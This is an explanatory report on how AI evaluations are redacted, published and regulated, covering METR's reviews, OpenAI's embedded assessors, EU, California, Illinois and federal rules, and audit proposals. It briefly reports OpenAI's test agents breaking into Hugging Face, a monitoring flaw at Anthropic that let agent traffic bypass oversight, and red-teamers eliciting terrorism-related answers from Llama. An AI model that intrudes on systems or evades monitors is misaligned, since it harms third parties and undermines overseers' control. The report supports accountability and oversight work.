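METR has sometimes described its redactions in more detail. When asked on the forum LessWrong about the evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, METR employee Lucas Sato said that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this is short, reveals no secrets, and lets readers judge whether the kind of material removed should matter.

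### Leaving without a trace

Any company could silently leave the four-company assessment any time before it approved non-public information for publication. The private reports came before the approvals, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. The public report would look the same if a fifth company had taken part, done badly and left. Brook's unreported test runs raise the same problem, except that the missing information there is scores rather than whole companies.

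METR discloses the silent exit and says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It offered the exit and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also left out some claims that were unflattering to the companies and neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, but readers can't tell whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that were favorable to the companies.

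METR could make withdrawals visible by publishing a salted commitment to each participant's name at the start and later opening the commitments for those that stayed. An unopened commitment would show that a company had left. People would quickly guess which one, because so few companies build the most advanced models, and some companies might then refuse to take part. Announcing only the number of participants would make guessing just as easy.

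### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and was on contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report ran to 91 pages, and OpenAI's own report, released the same day, ran to 37 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

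The inquiry covered seven specific questions and a period that OpenAI defined, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded related incidents during earlier training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can't learn about such exclusions from a redaction statement, which covers only text that was written and then removed, but the researchers listed the main ones at the start of their report.

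METR's researchers had expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. On 5 August, after they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two days. On 15 August, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts and invited them back for two more. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

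The researchers and OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, even if it was neither a trade secret nor dangerous. The report marks several of the places where OpenAI did so. For example, the researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. The researchers paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Readers can therefore see where a paraphrase replaces the original wording, but they have to trust the researchers to have paraphrased it fairly.

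The redaction statement is almost the same as the one in May. OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. But the researchers edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments, and a redaction statement doesn't cover such edits. If Brook moved its most damaging finding from page 1 to page 90 at Alder's request, the redaction statement would still be true because every fact would still be in the report.

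Only someone with the earlier draft could see what the comments had changed. A salted commitment to that draft, like the one suggested for Anthropic's private answers to METR, would have let a later investigator confirm that the draft was genuine.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI's report on the incident described the researchers' work as independent. Critics objected that an inquiry isn't independent if the company being investigated sets the dates, can remove any non-public fact and decides whether to invite the same people again. Some wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies wouldn't agree to it.

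Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) later also questioned the quality of the work. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine concluded that the work was "not exactly a complete study". It discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

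Wijk and colleagues concede much of the first charge. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They still stand by their substantive claims, and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

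OpenAI invited the researchers back after they had criticised its data, and the published report includes much that embarrasses the company, such as the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. This counts in OpenAI's favour, and the findings may well be accurate. But the critics objected mainly to the terms, which would let another company, or OpenAI after a worse incident, redact much more.

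CNA reported in October that METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI as part of a separate pilot review of its internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently.

### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026 the large AI companies began to promise "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

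Evaluators responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of organisations that test AI systems. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
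- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and they are free to publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from the data of customers and other third parties.

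The third condition also lets a company remove text only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are much narrower than OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. The time limit stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely by arguing over redactions, but it doesn't limit how long the removed text stays secret. "Intellectual property" is also broad enough to cause disputes, since the details of how a company trained a model are often both a trade secret and evidence of the model's risks. The five conditions don't expressly require a redaction statement.

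*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the Forum's members meet the first condition. It describes shared funders, and staff who move between the members, the companies and the charities that support them. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Such ties don't prove that a particular finding is biased, but they do mean that agreement between two evaluators may be weaker evidence than it looks.

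In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the Forum's written standard can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. The Hugging Face report describes a similar pressure in its footnote.

### The October dispute

In early October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their public promises. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

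The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

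Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

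These replies leave much of the report unrebutted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators' reports, which amounts to a veto. The evaluators it named were new firms, which are the least able to refuse and have no past reviews by which the public can judge their candour. There is some sign of real change for established evaluators, because Anthropic could redact METR's November review of its risk report but could no longer veto it.

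OpenAI's denial was narrower than the sources' allegation. A company that decides what counts as confidential can have a lot of influence over a report without approving the whole text. The disclosure is also worth little if OpenAI decides which redactions are "major". If the evaluator decides, the arrangement resembles METR's redaction statements.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody states it. Leading AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September. It included independent evaluation but didn't say how it should work, which left the terms to private negotiation.

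### The terms that OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of these organisations have described in detail what they may publish.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI will see the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

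Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The public could therefore read an accurate report on released models and not learn about a problem in a more advanced one. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the only recipient outside the company's management that Transluce names.

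Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, called "meta-transparency", as essential to the agreement. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

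The last right goes further than METR's redaction statements. METR can remain fully confident in a conclusion after a company removes the evidence from the public version, because METR has already seen that evidence, but readers haven't. Apollo is allowed to tell readers how much they lose when evidence is removed.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is only the company's word and is unrelated to the signed statements that enclaves produce. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

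The public will probably learn less from the other two arrangements. METR will study one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's staff find faults in models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

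Most of the criticism has been about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

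thezvi also quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who think the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. He is glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise.

Restricted access can do more damage than redaction, because an evaluator can't warn readers about the contents of a document it never saw. As a partial remedy, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks. It will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The pilot begins in December, so that record should be public in 2027.

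## Laws that send regulators more than the public sees

OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate what they could publish and who would receive the rest. A law can settle this for every large developer at once, and can punish false reports. The laws and codes written since 2025 all let developers withhold some text from the public, but they differ on whether the regulator can read it. The EU's regulator receives almost everything. Regulators in California and Illinois mostly receive the same redacted documents as the public, plus some confidential summaries.

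### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models. A company can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose rules on large-scale risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

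A company that signs has to write a Model Report and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes:

- a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with human scores
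- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety measures in place and their limitations
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The word "all" means that if Alder held Brook's three scores of 61.4, 72.0 and 73.5, it would have to report every one. A hash can't create such a duty, but even with the duty, the AI Office would need some way to discover that a run was missing.

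The random samples let officials see some of the evidence themselves, much as Cairn did when it opened some of Brook's entries. But the company draws the samples, and five is too few to be reliable. If 10% of a model's answers were dangerous, a fair sample of five would contain no dangerous answers 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, but it would get better evidence if the company first committed to every answer and the AI Office then chose which ones to open.

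The company can't withhold trade secrets from the AI Office. It may redact the report only where national security laws require it to. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it can't delay its argument that the risks are acceptable.

Reports by outside evaluators are an exception, because the company passes them on only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A restrictive contract between Alder and Brook could therefore keep Brook's findings from the AI Office. Under the Code, evaluators can still tell the AI Office directly what access they had.

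Under the Code, the company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to mark what it left out. It doesn't have to publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

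A summary is also harder to check than a redacted copy. Brook's public version contains parts of the full text, so readers can check those parts against the root. A summary is new text, so only someone who has read both documents can judge whether it is fair. The AI Office can do that, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to treat what it receives as confidential.

The Code handles revisions well. A company must give each update a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, and must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months.

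### What California keeps confidential

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

When such a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

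Late amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law doesn't require them.

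The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report on an attack still under way, but a weaker one for withholding an entire routine quarterly summary, including the parts that would help nobody cause harm.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as fully as the grounds for redacting allow. It must also keep the removed text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state.

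Suppose Alder blacks out its score of 71.4% and explains that it has removed "a test result that could help attackers". The Office of Emergency Services would see the number only if Alder volunteered it or the state obtained it in a lawsuit. Alder might not even need to redact the score. The law requires summaries of results, so Alder could write a vague one that omits the score, and the rules on redaction wouldn't apply.

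The law offers some protection against this by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether in public or to the state. Statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that violates the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue.

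Confidential reporting also depends on which incidents the law covers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face didn't trigger a mandatory report under SB 53. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits. Its SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments.

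New York's RAISE Act is a law of the same kind. The Daily Herald describes the Illinois law as similar in most ways to New York's and California's, but says it adds the country's first mandatory yearly audits. Readers in New York therefore depend on the developer's own account unless the developer chooses to bring in an auditor.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its obligations, not whether the model is safe, and describes any material deviations. If Alder set its danger mark at 90% and followed its procedures, it could pass the audit with a model that most experts would consider dangerous. The audit report might not include any test scores.

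The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. These conditions resemble those in the evaluators' open letter, but they are legally binding. The lead auditor signs the report, which describes the methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

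The developer receives the full audit report first. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, it then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. At first, therefore, both offices have no more of the report than the public does. The agency, but not the Attorney General, also receives a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, as in California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours.

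McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security as grounds for redaction. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. This is better than California's fixed five years, which can run out while people are still using the model.

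### Two kinds of report in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create national rules for advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026).

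The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million to undergo a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Developers that spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need continuing assessments by a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

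The bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary would receive the full compliance audit. It requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the report, and to make a redacted version available on request. But a more general rule requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any document it redacts before publishing under this part of the bill. The audit report is one of these documents, so the Under Secretary would probably get the full text, though Congress could make this clear by adding a sentence.

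The rules for the verifier are much stronger. At least every six months, it has to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't soften a finding before the government sees it, although this rule doesn't stop the verifier from showing the developer a draft. The verifier has to describe any material limits on its access, and its lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

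The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If a federal official or a participating state's attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the hidden text. Members of the public can't start a review, but the process lets someone other than the developer decide whether a redaction is justified.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. That would help check whether a test was run as described, which a copy of the report can't show.

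Goyal and colleagues studied what outsiders need for such checks. In their experiments on small models, access to a model's internal calculations helped the auditor most in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. To measure whether a model treated two groups differently, the auditor gained more from extra queries and computing power. The bill provides for access to "all other information reasonably necessary" but doesn't specify a number of queries or an amount of computing power, so a developer could satisfy an auditor's request for access and still leave it unable to test much.

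A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing any report on it until the model is released more widely, provided that the developer sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time it supplies the model.

### The rules side by side

| | Who receives the full version | What the public receives | How redactions are marked or limited | How long the original is kept | Penalty for a false statement |
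|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office | A summary, where needed | No marking required | Supporting documents for 10 years after release | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Nobody outside the developer | A transparency report, possibly redacted | Developer describes their character and the reason | 5 years | Up to $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 audit | Developer, from the auditor | A summary and a redacted report | Limited to listed grounds | Deployment plus 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million, for non-compliance in general |
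| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer, and probably the Under Secretary | A summary and a redacted report | Developer describes their character and the reason | Deployment plus 5 years | Up to $1 million a day, for false statements in the developer's own transparency reports |
| FRONTIER Act verifier's report | Under Secretary and developer; US Attorney General on request | A summary and a redacted report | Description of their character and the reason | 5 years, by both developer and verifier | Up to $1 million a day for the developer's response to the report; loss of licence for the verifier |

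The EU can impose by far the largest fines. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a request.

### Federal tests with little on the public record

The US government also tests models itself, which makes it an evaluator as well as a recipient. The laws above do not require it to publish its own redacted report.

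On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models for security flaws before public release. Six days later the details were no longer on its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page first showed an error message and later redirected to the site of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the tests. Reuters couldn't determine why the details were removed, and neither the department nor the White House responded immediately.

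The deletion removed the official text that people could have used to ask whether the government was keeping its promises. It can't have kept the agreements secret, because the press had already covered them. A saved copy of the text would help, as it would with METR's changing pages, if readers trust whoever saved it.

The White House has also talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the hacking risks of advanced models, and doesn't plan to publish the details. According to Semafor, the White House is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The public therefore knows roughly when the tests happen, but not how the government decides whether a model does badly or what happens if it does.

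In a third case, the testers finished a report that never came out. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US standards agency NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, the evaluation company that Rumman Chowdhury runs. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that the participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's model Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

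People familiar with the study told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the explanation rests on these accounts. In July 2025 the new administration's AI action plan called for the kind of testing the unpublished report describes.

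### The cases for and against secrecy

Officials have the same good reasons as other evaluators to keep test questions and working attacks private. Companies may also tell a regulator more if competitors can't get the information through a public records request. The Semafor columnist adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking ability could give the government a strategic advantage in both attack and defence.

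That advantage also gives the government a conflict of interest. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used program, one part of the government may want the flaw fixed and another may want to use it. Without a public record of the tests, outsiders can't tell which side usually prevails.

Critics of the White House's plan say that the US doesn't approve drugs by secret methods or safety-test cars in secret. The columnist accepts that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence but argues that the government has little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify that an AI model is safe. The columnist is right that the science is immature, but this makes publication more useful, since outside researchers could point out a method's weaknesses before officials rely on it.

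The comparison with drugs supports publishing the rules more than publishing every result. Drug companies keep some manufacturing details confidential, but they and the public know what evidence the regulator expects. The government could likewise say which models it tests, what abilities it measures and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the test questions and working attacks secret. None of the published information would help an attacker much.

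The NIST study shows the danger of letting officials alone decide what to publish. There may have been good reason to keep some of its 139 methods secret, at least until the companies had fixed the problems. But the participants reportedly found that some categories in NIST's own testing framework were too vague to use. Publishing that finding would have helped other testers and endangered nobody. A rule requiring officials to publish a redacted version within a fixed period, with a reason for each redaction, would have made it harder to withhold the whole study.

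A public register would have helped too. If NIST had listed the study there before starting it, with a planned publication date, anyone could have seen that the report was overdue.

### Keeping the original without a hash

SB 53, the EU Code's rules on Model Reports, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on audits and verification don't require a hash, a digital signature or a transparency log. The signatures that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require are certifications that make a named person answerable for the report. They don't show whether someone changed the report afterwards.

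Suppose Alder publishes a redacted report in California in 2028, with its score of 71.4% blacked out. In 2031, after an accident, the Attorney General demands the original, and Alder hands over a file that gives the score as 61.4%. The unredacted text matches the published version. The Attorney General can't tell from the file that Alder recently changed the score, because nobody outside the company had a copy or a hash of the hidden text in 2028.

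The duty to keep the original is still useful. Alder can't simply say that it deleted the text, and altering it would expose the company and its staff to much worse trouble than a bad score. Emails, backups or a former employee might also reveal the change. But the duty doesn't prove that the file Alder calls the original is unaltered.

A second copy held outside the company gives much better evidence. In Illinois, the auditor may have kept its own report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to keep its report and the supporting materials for five years, and the Under Secretary would have received the report on the same day as the developer. To alter the report, Alder would have to get several organisations to change their copies. However, the bill lets a developer forbid a compliance auditor to copy or retain the materials it reviews, so the evidence behind that auditor's report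 could exist only at the company.

The EU's arrangement is strong if the AI Office saves a copy of the report. The Code also lets a company deliver its report through a public link, and the company can later change the page at that link. The version number and changelog should show that a report was revised, but a dishonest company could change the report without updating either.

A hash would fix these weaknesses with little extra work. Alder would divide the report into parts, as Brook did, print the root *R* on the public version, and register it in a log on the day of publication. In 2031 the Attorney General could then check the hidden score against a value that Alder had fixed three years earlier. In a compliance audit, Alder could let the auditor take away the 32-byte hash of each document it had read. Salted hashes would reveal nothing about the documents, and the auditor could use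 them later to detect a substituted document.

A log would also let the public check whether Alder has sent California a confidential summary every quarter, which it can't do now. If the Office of Emergency Services registered a signed receipt for each summary, the public could spot a missing quarter without learning what the other summaries contained.

Some regulators may be able to ask for a hash with each submission without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set the formats and procedures for reports, and the EU's AI Office can specify the secure channel for receiving them. A regulator that asked for hashes would have to make developers keep the salts for as long as the original.

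## Audit proposals that set who receives which report

The laws mostly distinguish between two readers, the regulator and the public. Accountants have long also written reports for customers who depend on a company but can't inspect it. Two proposals from 2026 call for detailed outside audits of AI developers and specify who would receive which version of the results.

### Two reports from one examination

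A business that stores its payroll with a cloud company wants to know whether the data is safe there. Thousands of other customers may want to know the same thing, so cloud companies hire an accounting firm to examine their controls once for everyone, rather than have each customer send its own inspectors. In the US, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these examinations, which usually produce a SOC 2 report (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls).

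The report contains a description of the company's systems, management's statement that the controls meet the institute's criteria, and the accountants' opinion. The fuller "Type 2" version also lists the tests the accountants ran on the controls over a period of months, with the results.

A SOC 2 report includes a list of who may use it. The list usually covers the audited company, its customers and business partners, prospective customers, those firms' auditors, and regulators, provided they know enough to understand the report. This restriction is partly meant to prevent misunderstanding. The security of a cloud service often depends on steps the customer has to take, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, and a reader who didn't know that could think the service is more secure than it is. Companies usually also make readers sign a confidentiality agreement.

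The accountants can use the same work to write a SOC 3 report, which anyone may read. It includes their opinion, management's statement and a short description of the system, but leaves out the tests and their results. The public can therefore read the accountants' own conclusion instead of relying on the company's paraphrase.

The short report can still leave out a lot. Suppose the accountants check 25 people who left the company and find that two of their accounts stayed open for a week. The SOC 2 report lists this. If other controls made up for the lapse, the opinion can still be favourable, and people who read only the SOC 3 report will not learn about the lapse. The company also chooses which systems the examination covers and whether to publish a SOC 3 report at all.

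Some leading AI developers already hire auditors for SOC 2 examinations, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). These examinations can show whether a developer controls access to its servers, but not whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor's conclusion can bear:

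| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
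| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The meaning of an audit finding depends on the audit's level. Brook might report that it found no sign that Alder's model helps novices grow viruses. At level 1, this means that a few weeks of testing turned up no such sign, assuming that Alder told the truth. At level 4, the conclusion should hold even if Alder tried hard to deceive Brook. A short public report that omits the level therefore leaves out one of the most important facts, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state it.

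They recommend level 1 for every developer within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. In January they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

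The audits should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. Alder might sell a model with strong biology filters and give a research partner a version without them. An accurate audit of the first model would not cover the second, which is more dangerous.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse or lose its rating if those conditions change materially. A hash can't show that Alder still uses the filters Brook tested in March.

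### Who would receive the audit report

Under this plan, the company's board and relevant executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Outsiders would also get a standard account of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the auditor and the company disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator or a standards body would settle it.

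The plan gives customers less than SOC 2 does because it has no separate version of the report for them. A hospital that relies on Alder's model would read the same summary as everyone else.

The auditor's statement of fairness is a useful addition to a redaction statement, because a summary can mislead without omitting any important facts. The plan also covers edits that a redaction statement doesn't. The company could correct errors and respond to draft findings only at set points, and the auditors would document its responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Someone with access to that record could see whether a finding became milder after the company objected to it.

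Auditors have to see confidential information before anyone can receive a report. Brundage and colleagues take the term "transparency-security trade-off" from work on arms control, where evidence that a country is keeping a treaty may also reveal how its weapons work. AI audits have the same problem, because the transcript that best shows a model is dangerous may contain the dangerous instructions.

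The simplest remedies are for the company to vet auditors before they see the most sensitive material, and to divide that material among several of them so that no one person could leak it all. But dividing the material can hide problems. If one auditor reads the hazardous questions and another reads the filters' records, neither may notice that the filters miss the question the model answers best. The plan makes a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and that person would need to see enough of both the questions and the records to notice such a gap.

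Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then depend on the summary, which is a poor arrangement if the model belongs to the company under audit.

Their most ambitious remedy is a public certificate based on a zero-knowledge proof, which they say could make an independent auditor unnecessary. As with any proof of a score, someone would still have to judge whether the questions measure anything dangerous.

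### How much an embedded evaluator should publish

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, discuss evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The paper explains that working on site can protect secrets better than remote access, because evaluators can use the company's own devices in supervised rooms and don't have to send login details over the internet.

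People with such access can also find faults that outsiders would miss. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

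Charnock and colleagues compare four degrees of publication:

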